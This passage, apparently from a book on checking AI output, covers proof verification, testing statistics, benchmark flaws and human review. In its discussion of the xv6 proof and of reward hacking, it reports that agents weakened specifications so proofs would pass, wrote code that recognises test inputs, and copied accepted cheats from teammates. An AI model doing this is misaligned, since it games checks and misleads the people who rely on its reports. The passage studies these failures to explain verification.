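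The imaginary textbook's author may not know whether n exists, and the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues applies to people who follow a fixed procedure as much as to machines. But the author can still tell the translator whether they have a proof that n exists or were only assuming it. If they have a proof, the translator can put it into Lean and have it checked. If they were assuming it, the translator can write the assumption into the theorem, where every later reader will see it.

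## Checks that would finish but cost too much

Some checks are possible in principle but far too slow to carry out. Suppose an AI system writes a function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers. Rice's theorem does not rule out checking it, because there are only 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. If every run stops, a computer could try each pair and compare the result with the right answer. At a billion pairs a second, this would take about 10²² years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe.

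Programmers can often avoid testing every input by reasoning about many inputs at once. Suppose the function should return the average of a and b, rounded down, and the AI system wrote `(a + b) / 2`. A 64-bit addition drops any digit that doesn't fit, so if a and b are both 2⁶³, the sum and the average both come out as 0. A symbolic tool can find this error without trying pairs of inputs. It treats the 128 input bits as unknowns, translates the program and its specification into conditions on those bits, and uses a SAT solver to look for values that break the specification. Each binary digit of an addition needs a handful of conditions, so a few thousand are enough.

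When a is no larger than b, the function can use `a + (b - a) / 2` instead. For every such pair, half of b − a is at least 0 and at most b − a, so the result lies between a and b and fits in 64 bits.

Other short programs are much harder to analyse. For example, a program might multiply two 1,000-digit numbers and answer "yes" if the product equals a particular 2,000-digit number. A tool that could always find a "yes" input quickly would have to factor such numbers quickly, which is practically impossible.

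### State explosion

Programs that run for a long time or have many parts are also hard to check. Model checking, a technique from the early 1980s, explores every state that a system can reach and looks for one that breaks the specification. Each added part multiplies the number of states, which computer scientists call state explosion. A to-do list of 30 items, each ticked or not, has about a billion states, and a list of 40 has about a trillion.

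The number of possibilities also grows when programs run at the same time. If three programs take ten steps each, a computer can interleave their steps in about 5.6 trillion orders. A model checker doesn't have to follow each order, because many of them lead to the same state. Each program can be at one of 11 points, which gives only 1,331 combinations. But if the programs also share 20 yes-or-no settings, there can be up to 1.4 billion states.

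In 1990, Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke, Kenneth McMillan and colleagues showed how to check some systems with more than 10²⁰ states by describing whole sets of states with formulas. For example, "Items 1 and 2 are never both ticked" describes three-quarters of the to-do list's billion states in one line. This works well when the reachable states follow a simple pattern, but otherwise the formula can become too large to store.

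### Why neural networks are hard to verify

Neural networks have a similar problem, even when they are simple enough to describe in a few equations. In a common type of network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get a number z, and outputs

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

An engineer might ask whether any permitted input to a steering network could make it turn towards an obstacle. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that questions of this form are NP-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems in NP. If the answer is "yes", there is a short proof of it, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses a list of which neurons have a negative sum. With that list fixed, each neuron outputs either 0 or its sum, so the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve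 quickly. Finding the right list is hard because 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible lists.

To see why the problem is so hard, take a puzzle made of conditions such as "a or b or c", where each variable is true (1) or false (0). A network can compute

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the variables is 1, and 0 if none is. For "not a", it uses 1 − a in place of a. The network also has to rule out inputs such as 0.5, so for each input x between 0 and 1 it computes

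x − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Now ask whether some input makes every condition come out as 1 and every one of these extra values come out as 0. The answer is yes exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, and with them the dean's housing problem. The construction sometimes has to pass a negative number from one layer to the next, which a single ReLU neuron can't do. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gets round this with two neurons, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

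*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even when each layer has only four neurons. The calculations above assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is PSPACE-complete with rounding and specifications written in terms of bits. PSPACE contains every problem in NP and probably harder ones.

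These results concern the worst case, and some real networks are easier. If the engineer asks only about small changes to one input, most neurons may keep the same sign, which leaves few lists to try. A verifier can also calculate a range for each neuron, as the eBPF verifier does for each register, though it will then wrongly reject some networks. But a network that passes may still not do what the engineer needs. The engineer can specify precisely that slightly brightening a particular photograph must not change its label, but nobody knows how to write such a specification for "recognises pedestrians".

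### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In August 1998, Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 (about 74%) of space, the density of a grocer's pyramid of oranges. They reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to a finite list of potential counterexamples and used computers to rule out each one.

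The journal *Annals of Mathematics* gave the paper proving the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees, who held a seminar on it for three years. They had to consider computer code as well as the written argument. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) reports that Hales's part came to more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and that Ferguson had written another 137,000 lines of C. A computer proof of the four-colour theorem had needed fewer than 3,000 lines. The referees could not inspect everything, so they tested particular claims and studied the reasoning behind the programs. Every claim they tested was essentially correct.

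In 2002, after four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it. An editor told Hales that they had "run out of energy". The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it. The journal adopted a policy that the computer part of such proofs "may not be checked line-by-line".

Hales and colleagues later found an incomplete argument in one of the proof's central estimates and needed a substantial new argument to finish it. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that they also corrected hundreds of small errors. None of these made the theorem false, so the referees were right to believe the result, but the problems justified their decision not to certify the paper.

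### Twenty years of work for one theorem

Hales launched the Flyspeck project in January 2003 to produce a proof that a computer could check in full. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), he recalls that he did so partly out of frustration, to bypass the referees. The project finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of proof.

The final statement is short enough for any mathematician to check. Take balls of radius 1, and let N be the number of ball centres within a distance r of some fixed point. For every arrangement of balls, there is a number c such that, whenever r is at least 1,

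N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ turns this into a limit on density, π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term allows for balls that stick out at the edge, and it approaches zero as the container grows.

The main part of the proof takes a laptop about five hours to check, but nearly a thousand inequalities take another 5,000 processor-hours. Each inequality has to hold at every point of a box with up to six dimensions, so the computer calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For a one-dimensional example, suppose we want to prove that x(1 − x) is always below 0.3 when x is between 0 and 1. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, which shows only that the product is at most 1. If we cut the range into 16 equal pieces and multiply the largest values of the two factors on each piece, the largest bound is about 0.281, which proves that the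 product stays below 0.3.

The true maximum is 0.25, so proving that the product stays below 0.26 requires splitting the range into more than 50 pieces. In six dimensions, 50 pieces along each side would make more than 15 billion boxes. The Flyspeck team used sharper bounds and split only the boxes that needed it, but Hales reports that most of the computing time still went on small regions where an inequality only just holds.

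Flyspeck left two gaps. The team had rewritten the proof to make it easier to formalise, so the computer never checked the 1998 version. One part of the new proof was in a different proof assistant from the rest, and someone translated its conclusion by hand. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

### An operating system with a proof

In 2009, a team in Australia verified seL4, an operating system kernel. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and is 200,000 lines long.

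Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years and the proof about 20, although 9 of those went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The team proved that the C code does only what a more abstract specification allows, that it never crashes, and that every request to the kernel eventually finishes. They assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code are correct.

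By the time the team began the last stage of the proof, student projects and work on a second version of the kernel had revealed 16 defects. The proof then revealed another 144, many of them simple mistakes such as typos.

Keeping the proof up to date also took a lot of work. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, which took about a person-year to repair. Work on this scale made a full proof impractical for most software, which changes every week.

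### How much AI has cut the cost

The cost of writing formal proofs has since fallen sharply:

| Project | Completed | Lines of proof | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 2009 | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | About 500,000 | About 20 work-years |
| Much of a topology textbook | January 2026 | 130,000 | Two weeks and about $100 in AI subscriptions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | 13 million | 11 days, mostly by AI agents |
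| xv6 operating-system kernel | 2026 | 1.6 million | Two researchers, 102 days and under $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus servers |
| Poincaré conjecture | 2026 | 3.2 million | Three engineers, a group of mathematicians and about $25,000 for AI and servers |

The topology figures come from Urban (2026), *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, and the last row comes from *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compare AI and human costs more directly in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*. They used 30,000 AI agents to translate a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week, and estimate that the computing cost no more than a team of human experts would have.

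Lines of proof are a poor measure of output, because AI systems write long proofs. Published projects are also mostly successes. Anthropic reports that its first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed when the agents lost track of the project, and that a shared plan of the remaining steps fixed this. Even so, members of a community project had expected the same theorem to take years.

The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small operating system for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to verify xv6's 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Even if both researchers did nothing else for 102 days, the work took less than 0.6 person-years.

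In some respects they proved more than the seL4 team. Their proof covers the start-up code, the assembly code and the compiled program, so they didn't have to trust a compiler. It also covers eight processor cores running at once, which would normally cause a state explosion. They avoided this with a logic that tracks which core may use each piece of memory, so they could reason about one core at a time.

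In other respects they proved less. Their main theorem restricts what the system may display. If the user types "echo hello world", for instance, the system may respond only with "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. But a system that never displayed anything would also satisfy the theorem. The researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond, but they didn't prove that it always will. The seL4 proof, by contrast, guarantees that every request finishes.

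Less ambitious proofs now exist for widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They don't cover whether a library gives the right results.

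### The costs that remain

AI has done less to reduce the work of checking that a theorem says the right thing. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to file away the finished parts. It replied that one part, meant to show that files survive a power failure, was not finished. The theorem assumed that the computer had a fresh disk whenever it restarted, so it proved nothing about the files on the old one. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. Earlier in the project, agents had sometimes weakened a specification to make a proof easier, so the researchers moved specifications into separate files that agents were not supposed to change.

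Some of what people have to trust is also long. The definitions behind the xv6 theorem take up 4,627 lines, on top of an existing processor model of about 21,000 lines. That model had a bug too, found only because part of the proof failed.

Mathematicians have the same problem. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an AI system that translated a logic textbook and at first left two conditions out of a rule. Under the rule, if something holds for x, it holds for everything, which is valid only if x is arbitrary. Without that condition, one could assume that x is even and conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted the faulty rule. *EconCSLib* (2026) presents 20 economics papers that AI has fully translated into Lean. Together with four partial translations, they run to nearly a million lines. AI reviewers approved the translations, but as of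 July 2026 no person had confirmed that the statements match the papers, which the project calls the "expensive" part.

Keeping a proof up to date as its code changes now takes much less time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof for 26 new versions of xv6, and the median update took 35 minutes of an agent's time. The longest took about 12 hours, after a change in what the code did. Most of the others only moved code around in memory, so they can't be fairly compared with the seL4 change that took a person-year. Rechecking is also practical in this case, taking 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, though checking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

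### Needs that only the world can confirm

No proof can establish that a real processor behaves like its model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with other implementations of the same processor design. Such a comparison can reveal differences but can't rule them out. One of the bugs they found had escaped notice because people tested xv6 only on an emulator whose default setting differed from the official one.

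In medicine, very little of what the user needs can be proved. A health service that buys an AI system for reading mammograms wants fewer women to suffer or die from breast cancer, and it has to wait to find out whether that happens. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI read some of the women's mammograms, and two radiologists without AI read each of the others. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms.

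Nobody could have calculated those percentages on the day of the scans, because the total includes cancers that doctors diagnosed later, before the next screening.

Some cancers detected at screening would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers is also not quite what the health service needs. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better guide, since these are often more aggressive. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

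A rough calculation shows that this trial was too small to show whether AI affects these cancers. Suppose the group without AI had 90 of them. A 12% fall would mean about 11 fewer in the other group, but chance alone typically makes two counts of this size differ by about 13. If the true effect is 12%, a trial would need roughly 11 times as many women, or more than a million, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Measuring deaths would take even longer.

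### When a check is worth its price

Whether to pay for a check depends on how likely the output is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong output would do. Let p be the probability that it is wrong and L the loss from using it if it is. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. Suppose a check costs C, catches a wrong output with probability d, and rejects a right one with probability f, and that replacing a rejected output costs R. The expected loss with the check is then

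C + p(1 − d)L + [pd + (1 − p)f]R.

The middle term is the loss from false acceptances, and the last is the cost of replacing everything the check rejects, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a shop has a new checkout function with a 5% chance of a serious fault that would cost $20,000. Without a check, the expected loss is $1,000. A $300 review catches 80% of such faults but wrongly rejects 10% of good programs, and replacing a rejected program costs $200. With the review, the expected loss is $527, made up of $300 for the review, $200 for missed faults and $27 for replacements, so the review is worth paying for. For a throwaway script with the same 5% chance of a fault that would cost only $500, the expected loss is $25 without the review and $332 with it.

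The same reasoning shows why cheaper proofs matter. If a program has a 5% chance of a serious fault and a proof would almost certainly expose it, the proof is worth paying for when the fault would cost more than 20 times as much. At $150,000 per person-year, a proof that takes 20 person-years costs $3 million, so it is worth paying for only to avoid a loss of more than $60 million. The xv6 proof would cost less than $90,000 before server costs, which lowers the threshold to less than $2 million. These figures assume that the theorem covers the fault.

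Delay adds to the cost of a check. If the shop loses $400 for every day it waits, a two-day review costs another $800, bringing the total to $1,327, which is more than the $1,000 the shop would expect to lose without the review. The owner may also be able to limit the loss by launching the function, watching the first orders and switching it off if something goes wrong. That works for overcharging, because the shop can refund its customers, but not for a function that permanently deletes old records. The owner should check that function before launch, even if the wait is expensive.

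The health service can reverse a decision to use AI in mammography, but women whose cancers went undetected in the meantime will still have lost time. Waiting for a trial of a million women would also do harm if the AI helps. A reasonable compromise is to start using it, keep counting the cancers that appear between screenings, and have a second radiologist reread a sample of the scans, which costs far less than rereading them all.

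## What passing tests shows about an output

People usually test a program rather than use it unchecked or prove it correct. The shop owner needs the checkout function to charge the right amount for every order. Each test tries one order, so a set of tests, or test suite, covers a sample of the possible orders. Passing every test rarely proves that the function is always right, but it limits how often the function is likely to fail.

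### The rule of three

Suppose the function gets a fraction p of real orders wrong, and the owner tries it on n orders picked at random from real ones. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. A function that fails that often would rarely get through 300 tests. To find the failure rate at which a clean run has exactly a 5% chance, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

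n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n passes and no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), which sets out a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of trials needed without a failure: 29 for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A limit of one failure in a billion requires about three billion tests.

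The 95% means that a function with a failure rate above the limit would fail at least one test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that a function that passes is good. If a supplier delivers mostly bad functions, a fair number of those that pass may still be bad.

Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* discusses surgeons who report no deaths in a series of operations. After 30 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be nearly 10%.

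### What the rule assumes

The tests have to resemble real use. Suppose only ten of the owner's 300 test orders come from abroad, but half of the shop's real orders do. Even if the function passes all ten, it could still be getting up to about 26% of foreign orders wrong, which is 13% of all orders. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests sorting cases into classes and weighting the results by how common each class is in real use. That would reveal the problem here, but the owner would still need to test more foreign orders to solve it.

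Each test also has to provide new information. If the 300 orders are ten carts, each repeated under 30 customer names, and the function ignores names, the owner has in effect run ten tests and the limit is again 26%.

Finally, someone has to judge every result correctly. If the tester overlooks half of the wrong totals, the limit doubles to 2%. Tests written by the model that wrote the function may share its misreadings of the request. The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in repairing the programming language PHP, in which the repaired copy helped judge its own tests.

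### Faults too rare to find

Random tests are bad at finding rare faults. If one input in a million triggers a fault, the chance that 1,000 random tests find it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

Testing would need about three million random orders to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one order in a million. That fault would occur about once in 270 years at a shop with ten orders a day, but about once a day at a retailer with a million.

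Testers who can guess where a fault lies can test for it directly. Since shipping is free from $50, they would try carts worth $49.99, $50.00 and $50.01. Chosen tests like these find far more faults than random ones, but they don't resemble a typical day's orders, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them and a failure among them is weak evidence about the failure rate. As *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out, a counterexample shows that a program can fail but not whether it fails too often.

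Some software must fail so rarely that no practical amount of random testing could confirm its failure rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft controls, with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

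Engineers had hoped to avoid this by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied the idea to data from an earlier experiment. If one program kept improving along the same trend, it would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two of them agree on. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But different programmers tend to make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Engineers also can't confirm by testing that three highly reliable versions fail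 independently, because shared failures could be far too rare to observe and still common enough to violate the reliability requirement. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability one can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

The argument is weaker for software that runs quickly and is used only occasionally. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A checkout function might run in a microsecond, so a computer could test it on three billion orders in under an hour. The owner would still need three billion realistic orders and a reliable way to tell whether each total was right.

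### Getting more from the same effort

In property-based testing, a person writes a statement that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to test it. For the checkout function, the statement might be that adding an item never lowers the charge. The tool generates thousands of carts, adds an item to each and compares the charges before and after, so nobody has to work out the correct totals. However, a function that charges nothing for any cart would also pass this test. When the tool finds a failure, it searches for a simpler one, and might reduce a cart of 14 items to one item at $49.99 and another at one cent. Quickstrom, the tool that found a way to bring back a deleted to-do item, works on this principle.

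Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and reports where they differ, so an older version or a competitor's program can stand in for a list of expected results. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used it to recheck patches (changes to a program's code) that AI tools had written for SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and accepts a patch that passes a selection of the developers' tests. According to Wu and colleagues, 68 of 877 accepted patches failed when Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all of the developers' tests, and 260 showed suspicious differences from the developers' own fix on generated inputs. A difference is not always an error. When Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand, they judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could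 not decide about the other 51.

Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool makes a small change to a correct program, such as replacing "at least $50" with "more than $50", and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they would miss the same mistake in a new program, and someone can add a test with a cart worth exactly $50. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses deliberately faulty patches in this way to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to Wu and colleagues, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct. Before the main evaluation, the researchers had to revise or remove some new tests, in 53 of the 500 tasks, because they depended on peculiarities of the developers' fix.

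### Passing code that developers would not use

Even a correct patch may not meet the user's need. In *Research Update*, the evaluation group METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the developers' tests, which the model couldn't see, in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the results and found none ready to merge into the project, including the four that had passed the tests. One of those four had a fault in its main function, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked enough tests of their own. The researchers roughly estimated that a passing result would need another 26 minutes of work, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a developer to do the whole task.

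That study was small, and its reviewers did not work on the projects. METR (2026) therefore recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

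The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, which the projects had already merged, so their judgement was somewhat inconsistent or had changed since then. To allow for this, METR divided every approval rate by 68%, which would turn an approval rate of 34% into a score of 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

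Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. How much style matters depends on the user's intent. People who will maintain code for ten years need to be able to read and change it, but someone who will run a script once may not.

The study probably understates what AI models can contribute in practice, because each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewer the way a human developer normally would. The newest model in it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also far behind those available now. But the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which made approval easier.

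### Tests that are too loose or too strict

A test suite that is too loose passes bad work. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The tests for one task checked the text a function produced but not the code that later used this text to process web addresses. They therefore accepted a patch that fixed the function but didn't change the later code, which also needed fixing.

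A test suite that is too strict rejects good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read type hints, and its tests failed any patch that did not contain a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
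- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had a mixture of problems.

OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the 500, even if the other 362 have no flaws. That is more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated for the benchmark. METR found much less false rejection. When its maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks, only one task had a valid patch among them. The two results are compatible because flawed tests are likely to be concentrated among the tasks that strong models repeatedly fail.

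Researchers who audit failures will mostly find tests that are too strict, while those who audit passes will mostly find tests that are too loose. METR's main comparison and the work on differential testing started from passes, while OpenAI's audit started from failures.

OpenAI had recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation after finding that many of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. An AI-assisted review found 27% of the 731 tasks broken, and a panel of engineers found 34%. Some tests were too strict and others too loose. The best models' pass rate had meanwhile risen to 80%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks.

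Fixing both kinds of flaw at once is hard, because adding tests to catch more bad work can also reject more good work. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, AI systems wrote test suites for 619 tasks. A suite succeeded if it accepted the developers' fix and every sampled patch labelled correct, and rejected every sampled patch labelled incorrect. The best system succeeded on only 9% of the tasks.

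### When the tests shape the answer

The rule of three also assumes that the tests had no influence on the program. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the possibility that developers have already adjusted a system so that it will pass. A clean run can then provide almost no evidence of reliability, even if nobody means to cheat. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 random tests. If a model writes 20 such programs, each with different faults, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will pass the same 300 tests and can be delivered.

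Revising a program until it passes causes a similar problem. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, two models wrote patches for 449 tasks and revised them using the results of AI-written tests. Hidden tests then provided a separate check. Before revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the AI-written tests, but 50 of these failed the hidden ones. After revision, 251 passed the AI-written tests, but 64 of these failed the hidden ones. Revision therefore increased the number of patches that passed the AI-written tests by 22, but the number that passed both sets rose by only 8. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 9.

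Rewarding a model for passing tests strengthens whatever behaviour passes them, whether or not it meets the user's need. A model may also pass because it has already seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

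Some models go further and write code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this behaviour in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An honest agent would therefore fail the test or report the task.

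Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that did not see this sentence. The comparison is imperfect because the first group worked alone and the second worked in teams, though no agent in either group had seen a teammate's code.

Cheating also spread between agents. In one experiment, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

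These rates do not predict how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, where correct code can pass every test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. But the study shows that the same model may be honest in one setting and cheat in another, so a model's good record elsewhere does not show a user that a pass is genuine.

Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Code that recognises the visible inputs will usually fail on others. But hidden tests also lose their value if the model keeps learning from the results, even if it never sees the tests. The shop owner could withhold last month's orders and their correct totals from the model, then run the function on those orders once at the end. If the function fails and the model revises it, the next final check should use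 new orders.

### What tests do well

Many faults affect enough inputs for a few tests to find them. Butler and Finelli's example program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second and 0.26% after the third. Fifty random tests have a better than 99% chance of exposing a fault that affects one input in ten. Tests also caught most of the basic faults in METR's 2025 study. Of the 15 results the researchers reviewed, 12 had a fault in their main function, and 11 of those 12 had failed the developers' tests.

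A computer can also rerun hundreds of tests in seconds every time the code changes, whereas a reviewer has to read the new code. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on coding agents, argue that tests are most useful when they record a requirement once and save people from checking it repeatedly. Many requests to an AI system are too small or short-lived to justify writing tests. They are easier to justify for a checkout function that the shop will keep changing for years. Whenever a customer reports a wrong total, the owner can add that order to the tests so that the same fault does not return unnoticed.

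A test runs the actual program and exercises the compiler, settings and hardware that a proof may assume are correct. It can also check requirements that a theorem leaves out, such as xv6 responding at all.

If the function passes 300 realistic orders that weren't used to develop it, the owner can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than about 1% of orders wrong. With 1,000 orders a month and an average loss of $5 on each wrong total, the owner would lose no more than about $50 a month, which may be acceptable. A 1% error rate would be far too high for a function that can delete customer records, and keeping backups is more practical than running enough tests to make the risk negligible.

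## People and AI models as checkers

The shop owner can test a checkout function because every order has a correct total. A market report, contract summary, kitchen design or medical recommendation usually has no correct answer that a program could compute and compare with the output. The user, a colleague or another AI model has to read the output and judge it.

### Who checks, and how

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. In one open question, they asked whether people check AI output and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Most of the rest said they check rarely or never.

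A quarter of the 890 people said they compared the answer with another source, such as a search engine or the links the AI had supplied, which was the most common method. A few asked a second AI tool or a human expert. Some people said they don't check because they use AI only for fun, and others because they had found it reliable. Another wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

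About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. Kelley and colleagues note that people who do this will miss errors that look plausible. The survey also relies on what people say they do, and someone who opens one link in a ten-page report may say they checked it.

### How many errors people catch

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, measured how well people check AI answers and what helps them. An AI model filled in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding, for each of three news articles about protecting threatened animals. The researchers made sure that about 30% of the answers people saw were wrong but plausible. For example, one answer gave the location of a study in Scotland as Alberta, Canada.

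They then asked 162 people to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant to the answer. The last group saw an explanation of the answer written by an AI model.

| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct verdict | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
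| Verdicts that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. If people accept a fraction a of the right answers and w of the wrong ones, then

answers accepted = 0.7a + 0.3w

correct verdicts = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − w).

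Subtracting the second line from the first gives w = 0.5 + (answers accepted − correct verdicts)/0.6. For the group with AI explanations, w is 0.5 + 0.057/0.6, or about 60%, so the group caught only about 40% of the wrong answers.

The three groups did not differ significantly in their share of correct verdicts or in confidence, but they made different mistakes. People with an AI explanation accepted almost every answer, while people with retrieved paragraphs rejected answers too readily. The share of correct verdicts does not reflect this difference, and it would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If only 10% of answers were wrong and each group accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the group with AI explanations would have the highest share of correct verdicts, about 92%, while still missing most of the errors.

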